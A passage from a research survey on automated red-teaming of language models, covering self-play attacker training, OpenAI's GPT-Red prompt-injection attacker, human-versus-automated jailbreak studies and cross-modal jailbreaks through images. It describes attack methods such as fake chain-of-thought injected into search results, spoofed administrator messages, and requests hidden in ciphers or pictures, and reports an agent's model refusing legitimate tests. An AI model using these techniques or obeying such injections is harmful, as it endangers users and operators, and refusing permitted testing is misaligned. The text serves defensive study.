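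This guarantee holds only at exact equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues concede is hard to reach in practice. It also counts an answer as safe whenever the reward model rates it safe, so a defender could satisfy the theorem while giving harmful answers that the reward model misses.

The experiments give better reasons to use self-play. When Liu and colleagues trained the attacker alone against a fixed defender, 86.3 per cent of its attacks ended up using a single tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent. A defender trained alone became nearly perfect against the attacks in its training but did less well against others. On one set of adversarial requests, the original Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers 74.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50.5 per cent after defender-only training and 37.2 per cent after self-play. Self-play also cut PAIR's success rate from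 21.8 to 10.8 per cent. The success rate of X-Teaming, a method that attacks over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76 to 66 per cent.

If the judge in self-play stays fixed while the attacker and defender improve, they may learn to exploit its errors. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains an attacker, a defender and an evaluator in turn. The evaluator sorts replies into unsafe answers, simple refusals, and answers that are safe and helpful, for which the defender receives rewards of −1, 0 and 1 respectively. The evaluator learns from the majority vote of a panel of other models, so it can inherit mistakes that they share.

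The TriPlay-RL attacker must keep the meaning of the original request, and it earns rewards for success against several families of models, which makes it less likely to specialise in one partner. Its diversity penalty grows faster than the similarity *s* between a new attack and earlier successful ones. The penalty follows

*e*^(*ks*) − 1, with *k* = ln(11/6),

so it is 0 for *s* = 0, about 0.35 for *s* = 0.5 and 0.83 for *s* = 1. Tan and colleagues apply it to both wording and meaning.

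After 16 rounds of training, the largest attacker's success rate rose from 21.84 to 67.75 per cent against Qwen3-8B and from 60 to 90 per cent against a small Llama model. It rose only from 13 to 32 per cent against a version of Qwen3-8B that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, judged these attacks. Ten rounds of training reduced the success rate of attacks from the JailbreakBench benchmark against the largest defender from 31.5 to 4.6 per cent and left the defender's scores on reasoning tests about the same.

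### GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes self-play on a far larger scale at OpenAI. The researchers started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as OpenAI spends on the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. The resulting model, GPT-Red, mainly writes prompt injections, including both indirect injections and "direct" ones, in which a user's message tries to override the developer's instructions.

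Wallace and colleagues built most of the training environments from tasks OpenAI already used to train its models. In these tasks, a model browses the web, reads e-mail and calendars, calls other software or edits code. The training program picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address. GPT-Red can change only one tool's response or a few ordinary files. It usually receives the user's latest message and the original content of what it may edit.

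GPT-Red can test drafts of an attack before submitting a single final one. It writes a draft to a file and calls a tool that runs the defender on it. The tool returns what the defender did, often with the probabilities of the defender's tokens and comments from judge models. GPT-Red can then revise the file or write a program that tries many variations. With the same number of queries, an attacker that could revise its drafts succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts, and the gap grew with the number of queries. IDEATOR had shown no clear benefit from revision, but its searches lasted only three rounds.

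GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the malicious goal, unless the final attack breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not control. The defender earns a reward for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task. Simple programs can check the outcome of many direct injections, such as whether the defender revealed a PIN. In a smaller set of jailbreak environments, a rubric scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. Filters there reject attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the defender to rephrase it.

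In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often ended up with a narrow range of tactics. An attacker trained against a defender that did not learn became better at beating that defender but worse against others. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different strengths. In an early run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on another, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each defender's weakness.

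Early in training, GPT-Red's attacks were simple demands to ignore earlier instructions. Later attacks were more elaborate. The best known of these imitates the defender's chain of thought, the working notes that a reasoning model writes before it answers. GPT-Red puts false notes into a search result, and the defender continues from them as if they were its own. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, whose work on privileged text Willison summarised, discovered the same attack at the same time.

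OpenAI tested GPT-Red outside its training environments by having it attack GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's own copy of the scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people had attacked AI agents. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for the human testers. Training accounts for only part of this lead. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, without special training, roughly matched the people when it wrote a single attack and did considerably better when it could query the target. They caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

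In another test, GPT-Red attacked Vendy, an AI agent made by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation for practice. It then achieved its three goals on the real machine: it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. It changed the price by adding false data to its message so that the message seemed to come from a trusted administrator. The simulation closely resembled the real agent, so the test is weaker evidence of what an attacker with no knowledge of the system could do. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were in testing at the time of the post.

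GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 both attempted ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini. They did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept making progress.

### What the training did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 with reinforcement learning on GPT-Red's attacks, as it had trained previous models on attacks from earlier attackers. Wallace and colleagues ranked one set of attacks by how often each had succeeded against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also excluded from training one dataset in each kind of task and all coding-agent tasks.

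The published failure rates for GPT-5.6 range from almost nothing to nearly half:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Failure rate (per cent) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05 | OpenAI |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | below 4 | Wallace and colleagues |
| A collection of direct injections with false chains of thought | 4.1 | Wallace and colleagues |
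| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | below 23 | MIT Technology Review |
| Strong attacks and kinds of task kept out of training | 11 to nearly 50 | Wallace and colleagues |

The figure of under 23 per cent comes from MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, which adds that more than 90 per cent of the same attacks had worked against GPT-5. It is consistent with the 0.05 per cent because the two figures describe different sets of attacks. If five of 10,000 attacks still work on the new model, its failure rate is 0.05 per cent. If all five are among the 22 attacks that did best against older models, the same model's failure rate on those 22 is 5 ÷ 22, or just under 23 per cent. The real sets may differ in other ways too. OpenAI's 0.05 per cent covers only direct injections, while the magazine does not specify the kind of attack or how OpenAI chose the strongest ones.

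The last row of the table is a better guide than the first to how GPT-5.6 copes with unfamiliar attacks, because the first row tests it against the attacker whose attacks it was trained on. Some of the failures in the last row may be grading errors, since Wallace and colleagues warn that mislabelled or ambiguous cases can keep any model from a perfect score. They also reran the human-written attacks from the 2025 competition, and none succeeded after they corrected one grading error. But those attacks were fixed texts written for older models.

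OpenAI measured all these figures on its own models. The improvement over earlier models is large enough on several tests that it is probably real. OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary capabilities and no rise in over-refusal. Someone outside the company needs to confirm the exact rates, which will be difficult because OpenAI does not intend to release GPT-Red.

MIT Technology Review reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation and at attacks that use images. Wallace and colleagues confirm that it had less training on both, and on jailbreaks. It practised with an image generator and once produced a convincing coffee-shop receipt with a false web address for stolen data. But the success rates for prompt injection are weak evidence of how well GPT-5.6 resists attacks through images.

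They also provide little information about jailbreaks. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 system card that it ran a separate automated search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor, and that it plans continuous automated red teaming after release. RedDarwin's agent still jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol on every request in its test.

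## The argument for automation, and what people still find

Anyone who builds an attacker model assumes that programs should write at least some of the attacks. The argument for this has four premises:

1. There are too many possible inputs for people to cover.
2. Programs find failures at least as well as people do for the same effort.
3. Training a robust model takes more attacks than people can write.
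4. Attacker models improve as their targets improve, so testing keeps pace.

People conclude from these premises that automation is cheaper than human testing, that it is better, or that it can replace human testers. The last conclusion follows only if we also assume that human testers find nothing important that programs miss.

### Too many inputs to cover

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the usual argument that manual testing can turn up serious failures but covers only a small share of possible prompts and produces results that are hard for others to reproduce. Even the list of known attack methods is now too long for one person to work through. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that can use more than 45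 attack methods and more than 450 "transforms", which rewrite a prompt by, for example, translating or encoding it. Pairing one method with one transform gives over 20,000 combinations for each goal.

The tester describes a goal in ordinary language. The agent chooses methods and transforms, writes and runs the attack program, and sorts the results by severity. In the main trial, a single operator used the agent on Llama 4 Scout, a mid-size open model that Meta released in April 2025. The agent carried out 674 attacks on 68 goals in about three hours, totaling 7,727 trials. It used TAP, a related method called Graph of Attacks with Pruning, and Crescendo, which starts a conversation innocently and escalates over several turns.

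Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of 85 per cent, but only 401 of the 674 attacks, or 59.5 per cent, produced full jailbreaks. Another 20 partly succeeded and 253 met refusals. The paper does not define the 85 per cent, but it matches the share of 573 "findings" of any severity in 674 attacks. Only 421 attacks fully or partly succeeded, so if each attack gave at most one finding, at least 152 findings came from replies that the paper counts as refusals. The 59.5 per cent is the safer figure, though the same model, Kimi K2, both wrote the attacks and judged the replies.

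Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges make mistakes and that a test covering all the methods and harms would take days. They have not compared the agent's choices with an expert's. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* adds that the result is weak evidence about current frontier models.

The agent also sometimes refused to run tests. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the model running the agent could mistake a legitimate test for a harmful request. Models with strict safety training refused to carry out attacks involving sensitive subjects such as self-harm and chemical or biological weapons, which is why the trial used a Kimi model. A team that didn't notice these refusals could end up with no tests for some of the worst harms.

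People can't cover the space of inputs, but programs can't either, and 7,727 trials are also a tiny part of it. The number of different weaknesses found matters more than the number of prompts. Perez and colleagues discovered this when most of their attacker's questions came to contain the same word. Someone who understands the target can also rule out much of the space in advance. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that testers needn't try attacks written in base64, a way of encoding text, on a small model that can't read it. But their team at Microsoft found fully manual testing impractical as the number of products and possible attacks grew, so it built an open-source tool, PyRIT, to automate part of the work.

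### Failures found for the same effort

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, compared automated and manual attacks using 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a free site where people practise attacking AI systems. Dreadnode runs Crucible and employs the researchers. The attempts cover 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. In many challenges, the user has to extract a secret string from the target's instructions. In others, the user has to make the model produce an exact phrase or misuse a database. The site verifies solutions by their secret strings or signed tokens, so the results depend much less on a judge model than most in this field.

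Users could type into a chat window or send prompts from a program, and Mulla and colleagues had to infer which they had done. They divided each user's attempts at a challenge into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. In the clear cases, they used simple rules: a session with over 1,000 prompts, or more than 40 within a minute, counted as automated, and one with ten or fewer counted as manual. They also labelled 159 sessions by hand, then trained a classifier on features such as the number of prompts, the regularity of their timing and the variety of internet addresses. Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o read the prompts in sessions the classifier flagged, and a flagged session counted as automated if either model classified it that way. In total, 868 of 19,823 sessions were labelled automated.

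Users who automated any of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for those who worked only by hand. Within the first group, purely automated work succeeded in 76.9 per cent of cases and work that combined both methods in 63.1 per cent.

Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. Automation may still have saved users time, but the logs don't show how long they spent writing their programs. Users also chose their own methods, and those who wrote programs were probably more skilled or more determined than the rest. Since users set up the automation themselves, the study mostly compares people working with programs to people working without them.

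Manual attacks had a higher success rate than automated ones on five of the 30 challenges. These involved extracting protected information from a model, getting a secret past a limit on the length of the reply, and reaching a database through a model. But the groups using automation were very small, with only about two users in one case. Mulla and colleagues think people are better at tasks that need creative reasoning or attention to context. One user extracted a secret on the twelfth attempt by turning it into a guessing game, while an automated attack on a database worked on its 614th attempt, with a misspelt table name.

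Successful manual work was also faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated work. Elsewhere the paper reports that it was 5.2 times faster, which doesn't match these medians. People have little reason to write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in two minutes.

The previous year, people had beaten automated attacks by a wide margin. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had experienced testers attack versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. The goals were 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per behaviour in an ordinary chat window, and a second tester started afresh if the first only partly succeeded. Both a human reviewer and GPT-4o had to accept a jailbreak before it counted. The researchers also ran six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR,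 on three of the defences. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Attack | RR | LAT | DeRTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 51.7 | 75.4 | 87.9 |
| Any of the six automated attacks | 8.3 | 10.0 | 68.3 |
| Best single automated attack | 5.4 | 5.8 | 35.0 |

These figures may reflect the use of conversation more than the use of human testers. All six automated attacks used a single message, while 91.6 per cent of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the results one-to-one, and say that human testing costs orders of magnitude more. The successful attacks on RR took 13.9 minutes on average. If each failed attempt took one tester the full half-hour, attacking RR required about 87 hours, excluding review.

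Automated attacks can now run over several turns too. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo because its code was not yet public, but two years later Dreadnode's agent used it as one of its methods against Llama Scout. The size of the human lead in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to the lead today. A more lasting lesson is that automated attacks may hide differences between defences. RR and LAT looked almost equally strong against the six attacks combined, but people broke LAT 23.7 percentage points more often than RR.

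More recently, in one set of scenarios, GPT-Red found working attacks in far more of them than human testers had. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why such comparisons are difficult. Open competitions attract beginners as well as experts, so the average result understates what a skilled attacker can do. Programs also make many more attempts than people, so counting attempts before the first success can make an efficient program look bad. On the available evidence, programs find more failures per hour of a tester's time when the goal is clear and success is easy to check, but people often need far fewer attempts.

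### Attacks to train on

Wallace and colleagues argue that collections of attacks from human testers, prompted models and real users are too small for training, because a model trained on them soon learns to resist only the patterns they contain. Human collections are small by the standards of model training. Li and colleagues published 537 successful conversations, and even Ganguli's large exercise produced fewer than 40,000 attacks.

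In a smaller experiment before the main GPT-Red run, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its attacks on the defender, and a model that trained alongside the defender. The third produced the most robust defender on held-out tests of direct prompt injection, and did so fastest. This is good evidence for training against an attacker that adapts, but only indirect evidence about the number of attacks needed, because none of the defenders trained on human attacks alone.

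A large collection can also be narrow, and a program needs guidance on what to attack. In the interview study *Organization Matters* (2025), one practitioner says that experts from different fields must first write example attacks and principles, which developers can then use to train automated tools for areas where no data exist. Training may still depend on people for the first few hundred attacks, even if it needs more than people can write.

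### Attackers that improve with their targets

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested whether better models make better attackers. They tried more than 600 combinations of attacker and target on 50 harmful requests, using PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and a method based on persuasion techniques. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and found that attackers' average success rate rose almost linearly with their scores. Scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy predicted success better than scores in science and engineering, perhaps because these attacks rely heavily on persuasion.

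For any one target, success depended on the gap between attacker and target. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bδ*,

where *p* is the success rate, *δ* is the attacker's lead over the target in ability, and *a* and *b* are constants for that target. The curve is S-shaped. Suppose that an attacker with the same ability as the target succeeds half the time, so *a* = 0, and that *b* = 1. Attackers one, two and three units behind then succeed about 27, 12 and 5 per cent of the time. An attacker that stays the same while targets improve soon becomes ineffective.

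Panfilov and colleagues also apply this to people. They model a human tester as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8 per cent and predict steadily fewer successes as models improve. But an exam score is a doubtful measure of a person's skill at attacking models, and people also share tricks, use software and look for weaknesses outside the model. Safety training matters too, since four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted. The targets were models from early 2025 or before, and RedDarwin's later jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol showed that strong models are still not safe.

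A more serious difficulty is that better models don't automatically become better attackers. Safety-trained models usually refuse, so Panfilov and colleagues had to fine-tune their attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples to stop the refusals, which they could do because they had the weights. OpenAI could likewise turn GPT-5.5 into GPT-Red, but an outside group testing a new closed model may have only a weaker open model to attack it with. Automated testing is therefore more likely to keep pace inside the leading companies than outside them.

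### Cheaper, better or a replacement

Automation makes each additional attack cheaper, though the total cost may still be large, as it was for GPT-Red. Someone also has to read the results. The three-hour test of Llama Scout produced 232 findings labelled "critical". Help Net Security argues that the valuable skill becomes triage, or deciding which findings are real risks for a particular product and which are errors by the judge.

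The case for automation depends on knowing what to look for. An automated search needs a goal, and nobody has written one yet for a new kind of harm. Microsoft's testers wondered whether a persuasive language model could run scams, so they jailbroke one and connected it to speech software that let it talk with a victim. Testers working from a standard list of harmful requests would not have thought to build that system.

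In another Microsoft operation, testers combined several weaknesses. They first wrote prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover the names of a product's internal functions. They then used another injection, hidden in outside content, to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. They wrote the injections by hand, and the attack depended on understanding the whole system.

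Dheekonda, who has an incentive to promote his agent, told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at finding new chains of exploits, planning over many steps and deceiving people in ways that depend on context. They also do better on systems that few people have attacked before. This is an informed opinion, since nobody has formally compared the agent with experts.

Local knowledge is another reason to keep human testers. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) notes that researchers consider automated methods limited in creativity and coverage. It cites Adversarial Nibbler, which recruited people from diverse communities to find failures in image generators. Someone from a particular town may recognise a local insult or rumour that a judge model would pass as harmless.

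But general skill at attacking models is not always enough. Li and colleagues also tested a model that had undergone "unlearning", a process meant to remove dangerous biological knowledge. Their testers, who lacked technical training in biosecurity, spent 240 hours trying to recover that knowledge. The testers' success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined, but lower than their own rate against any of the HarmBench defences. Li and colleagues suspect that attackers need expertise in the subject.

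People are also needed to judge how serious a failure is. Dreadnode's program rates severity from the type of goal and the judge's score. It gave a job advertisement in gendered language the maximum score of 1.0 and a severity of "high". The rating formula does not include what a company will use the model for. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that the same model poses far greater risks when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. Dreadnode lets human reviewers correct the ratings.

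Human testers may also notice problems that the attack success rate does not measure. One of Li's testers reported that RR produced gibberish whenever certain words came up, so an innocent question about what doctors do could ruin the conversation, yet this behavior looks like good security when judged only by attack success rate.

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares the push to automate red teaming with the earlier automation of content moderation, and argues for tools that protect testers' expertise and well-being. Automation could help with well-being, since reading violent or abusive text all day is unpleasant and a program could do much of it while people review the unclear cases.

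This evidence supports using programs for the many tests that people would find slow or repetitive, but none of it shows that automation can replace people.

### People find an attack, programs find its variants

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) favours a hybrid approach that combines automated testing with human oversight, and Microsoft's team uses PyRIT in this way. In the colour game, a person might notice that the chatbot gives away "green" when it translates from French. A program could then try the trick with all 600 combinations of 50 languages and 12 colours, and a judge model could sort the replies into successes and failures. The tester would read the successes and a sample of the supposed failures, in case the judge had mislabelled any. After the developer changed the chatbot, the program could run all 600 again.

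According to Panfilov and colleagues, people discovered the attacks that unfold over several turns, phrase a request in the past tense, or split a harmful request into pieces. Automated methods had not found these attacks, which worked on many models. Once people have found such attacks, programs can repeat them with little effort, as Crescendo does with gradual escalation. Programs also find attacks that people rarely would, such as GCG's meaningless suffixes.

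Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise a strategy and programs carry it out. Their data offer little direct support for this, since users who mixed manual and automated work did worse than those who only automated. But users may have switched methods because they were stuck, which would make mixed work look less effective than it is. A fair test would assign testers of similar skill to work by hand, with programs or with both, and give them the same number of hours. Neither Mulla's team nor Li's ran such a test.

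## Why safety training in text fails when an image is added

A vision-language model may refuse a typed request but answer the same request when a picture carries part of it. This difference is the cross-modal safety gap. For one set of requests, one target and one judge, its size is

gap = success rate with the picture − success rate with text alone.

If a model answers 4 of 100 forbidden questions when they are written as text and 24 when they are presented in pictures, the gap is 20 percentage points. The gap can also be negative, since a model may fail to understand a request hidden in a picture.

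### Four ways to attack through a picture

The chatbot that must not say "green" can illustrate four kinds of cross-modal attack.

The simplest attack is to send the words as an image. For example, an attacker could write "What colour is grass?" in black letters on a white background. FigStep, a well-known attack, puts harmful requests in images this way.

An attacker who has the model's weights can optimise the pixels instead. They start with an ordinary photograph, perhaps of a beach, and change each pixel slightly. If *I* is the photograph, *δ* the set of changes, *t* the typed question and *y* the answer the attacker wants, they look for the *δ* that minimises

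−log *p*(*y* | *I* + *δ*, *t*),

while keeping every change below some small limit. GCG minimises the same kind of quantity by changing tokens. A person still sees a beach, but the model becomes likely to answer "green".

A picture can also change the context of a request made entirely in text. The chatbot refuses to say what yellow and blue paint make, but it might answer if the question came with a photograph of children in an art class, because the question would then look like part of a lesson.

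Finally, the forbidden meaning may arise only when the text and picture are combined. Suppose the user asks "What colour is this?" and attaches a photograph of a lawn. The question is innocent by itself because most things aren't green, and so is the photograph, because the user might want to know how often to mow. Together they lead the chatbot to break its rule. Researchers call this "safe inputs, unsafe output".

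Optical character recognition can extract the words in an image so that an ordinary text filter can check them. It doesn't help with the lawn request, because neither the text nor the image contains anything forbidden on its own.

### Why two separate filters are not enough

Suppose a school canteen uses an assistant to approve meals. Ana is allergic to peanuts and Ben to shellfish. Each request has a text that names the child and a picture that shows the food:

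| | Picture 1: peanut bar | Picture 2: prawn salad |
|---|---|---|
| Text A: "Serve this to Ana" | harmful | harmless |
| Text B: "Serve this to Ben" | harmless | harmful |

One filter checks only the text, another checks only the picture, and the system stops a request if either filter flags it. To stop Ana's peanut bar, the text filter must flag "Serve this to Ana" or the picture filter must flag peanut bars. Flagging the text would also stop her prawn salad, and flagging the picture would also stop Ben's peanut bar, though both meals are harmless.

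If the canteen instead stopped a request only when both filters flagged it, it could not block both dangerous meals without blocking the safe ones. To stop Ana's peanut bar and Ben's prawn salad, the filters would have to flag both texts and both pictures, so the system would stop all four meals. The rule would work if Ana's peanut bar were the only dangerous meal, because the filters could then flag only Ana's text and the peanut picture.

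Scores don't solve the problem either. Suppose the text filter gives each text a suspicion score and the picture filter does the same for each picture. The system may combine the two scores by any rule, such as adding them, averaging them or taking the larger one, as long as raising a score never turns a stopped request into an allowed one. Now suppose the system stops both harmful meals.

- If *s*(A) ≥ *s*(B), then Ana's prawn salad looks at least as suspicious as Ben's. The system stops Ben's, so it also stops Ana's, which is harmless.
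- If *s*(B) > *s*(A), then Ben's peanut bar looks at least as suspicious as Ana's. The system stops Ana's, so it also stops Ben's, which is harmless.

One of these must be true, so the system always stops at least one harmless meal.

This matters more when the harmless combinations are common. If Ana orders 1,000 meals and one contains peanuts, a text filter that flags her name blocks 999 harmless meals to stop one dangerous one, so the canteen would probably switch it off.

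The proof applies only to filters that check the text and picture separately. A vision-language model receives both, so in principle it could refuse the two harmful meals and allow the others, but whether it does depends on its training.

### Printed words in seven languages

In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) measured how model safety differs between harmful requests sent as text and the same requests sent as images of that text. They took requests from AttaQ, a public collection of 1,402, and translated them from English into six other European languages. They sent each request as text and as a plain one-line image, both with and without a system prompt that told the model to ignore its safeguards. They drew three samples of 140 requests and tested every version on three models in June 2025, using GPT-4o to judge the replies.

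The table gives the average success rates, in per cent, without the added prompt. The first number in each pair is for text and the second for the image:

| Language | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2-VL 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 → 5 | 11 → 4 | 2 → 3 |
| Spanish | 1 → 10 | 2 → 4 | 1 → 2 |
| French | 1 → 13 | 4 → 8 | 1 → 4 |
| German | 2 → 19 | 5 → 5 | 4 → 7 |
| Czech | 1 → 15 | 4 → 19 | 2 → 22 |
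| Slovenian | 2 → 21 | 5 → 22 | 9 → 29 |
| Valencian | 1 → 32 | 3 → 6 | 5 → 16 |

Requests sent as images succeeded more often than the same requests sent as text in 19 of the 21 comparisons, but the gap in English was small, and on Llama 4 Scout the English text succeeded more often. A test in English alone would have missed most of the problem. GPT-4.1 mini resisted Slovenian text almost as well as English text, and it resisted English images fairly well, yet it answered 21 per cent of the requests that came as Slovenian images. It explicitly refused 79 per cent of the Slovenian requests when they came as text, but only 54 per cent when they came as images. A developer who tested languages and images separately could easily have concluded that the model handled both well.

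Adding a jailbreak system prompt had mixed effects. On Llama 4 Scout, it raised the success rate of attacks in English text from 11 to 21 per cent. On GPT-4.1 mini, it never made the images more effective and usually made them less effective. Derner and Batistič suggest the prompt sometimes triggers the model's safety training.

The researchers used machine translation and checked only some of the translations. Because the text and the image contained the same translation, errors can't easily explain the difference between the two, but they could still distort the comparison between languages. The researchers tested only text in the Latin alphabet and relied on a single judge model, whose verdicts they checked on a subset of the conversations.

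### Meanings hidden in pictures

In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (May 2026), Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues tested attacks that hide a request more thoroughly. They started with harmful requests from HarmBench and, for most of the attacks, replaced up to four revealing words in each with placeholders such as *X*₁. In the colour game, "Say green" would become "Say *X*₁". Pictures then supplied the missing meaning in one of four ways.

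The visual cipher encodes the whole request. One picture is a key that matches symbols to words, and another shows the request as a row of those symbols. Object replacement swaps the object that would give the request away for a harmless one and keeps the scene around it. For example, a picture of someone pushing a lawnmower through a field of bananas would suggest grass. Text replacement changes a word on a familiar object, such as the cover of *Anne of Green Gables* with "Green" changed to "Banana". The visual riddle uses analogies. A picture might pair a lemon with a patch of yellow, then a leaf with a question mark.

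Each attack had a text version for comparison. The text cipher, for example, used nonsense words instead of symbols, and the two replacement attacks shared a text version that swapped words in ordinary sentences. Every prompt included an instruction to decode the hidden meaning and then carry out the request. Without it, targets often just described the picture.

Three judge models scored each reply, and an attack succeeded only if a majority rated the reply clear, relevant and usable. A request counted as a success if any of five attempts worked or, for riddles, if any combination of the candidate riddles did. The table gives success rates in per cent, with text first and pictures second.

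| Target | Cipher | Object replacement | Text replacement | Riddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 → 40.9 | 8.1 → 4.1 | 8.1 → 12.9 | 39.6 → 13.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 → 97.5 | 58.8 → 52.0 | 58.8 → 32.8 | 67.9 → 52.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 → 8.2 | 16.9 → 11.5 | 16.9 → 14.4 | 24.5 → 13.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 → 86.2 | 29.5 → 35.6 | 29.5 → 51.5 | 51.6 → 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 → 87.4 | 39.0 → 41.1 | 39.0 → 58.1 | 62.3 → 38.4 |
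| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 → 14.5 | 19.0 → 45.6 | 19.0 → 48.6 | no text figure; 6.3 |

Azulay and colleagues emphasise the cipher's result on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is the clearest example of the gap. With one attempt per request instead of five, the success rates were 15.1 per cent for pictures and 4.4 per cent for text. But across the whole table, pictures had the higher success rate in only 11 of the 23 comparisons. The results support the claim that safety training on text doesn't automatically carry over to pictures, but not the stronger claim that attacks generally work better with pictures.

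The riddles were less effective as pictures than as text on every model with figures for both. Azulay and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because the models misunderstood picture riddles more often than written ones. They warn that such attacks may become stronger as models get better at interpreting images. This is plausible, because a model that misunderstands a request hasn't refused it. Any other low number in the table may also reflect misunderstanding instead of refusal.

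These attacks only approximate the lawn example, in which the text and the image are each harmless alone. The cipher's key contains the words of the request in plain English, so a filter that read the key could flag it. The riddles come closer because each picture is harmless alone, but the text openly tells the target to solve a puzzle and act on the answer, which few ordinary users would do. The more elaborate methods also did not always beat simpler ones. FigStep, which simply prints the request in an image, succeeded on 45.9 per cent of requests against Claude Haiku 4.5, more than any of the four new picture attacks did.

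The three judges all agreed on 84.3 per cent of 3,975 replies. Two of them, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also targets in the experiment.

### Refusals learnt without images

One proposed cause of the gap is the order of training. Developers have often taken a language model that had already learnt to refuse harmful typed requests, attached an image encoder, and trained the combination to describe pictures and answer questions about them. If this later training included no harmful requests with pictures, the model had no examples of refusing them.

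On this account, even an image with no content might weaken refusals. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, March 2026) reports that adding a blank image to harmful typed requests raised their success rate by about 28 percentage points on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023. A blank image can't explain or disguise anything, so its presence alone must have affected the model.

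An experiment from October 2026 had a different result on newer models. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, are a different team from the one behind the January survey. They sent 313 harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT to five models, first as text and then with an unrelated, harmless photograph. The success rates, in per cent, were:

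| Target | Text only | With a harmless photograph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 8.6 | 10.9 |

The photograph made almost no difference. The two experiments used different requests, pictures and judges, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole contrast with LLaVA-1.5. Perhaps developers now include images in safety training. The results from seven languages fit this idea, since the gap was small in English, where safety training is probably most thorough, and large in Slovenian.

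This evidence is indirect, because none of these researchers trained two copies of the same model to refuse, one before adding the image encoder and one after, and compared them. The order of training is a good explanation for the weakness of older models, but it can't by itself explain why some pictures still get past the safety training of models that refuse even when a harmless photograph is added.

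### Image vectors beyond the reach of safety training

A second explanation is that the vectors the connecting layer makes from a picture may not resemble those of any words. Safety training on text adjusts how the model responds to the vectors that text produces, so a picture may move the model's internal state to a region where this training had little effect.

Wei and colleagues tried to measure this movement. As a model processes an input, each layer produces a vector for each token. They recorded the vector *h* for the last token before the answer and compared its values with and without the picture:

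Δ*h* = *h*(picture and text) − *h*(text alone).

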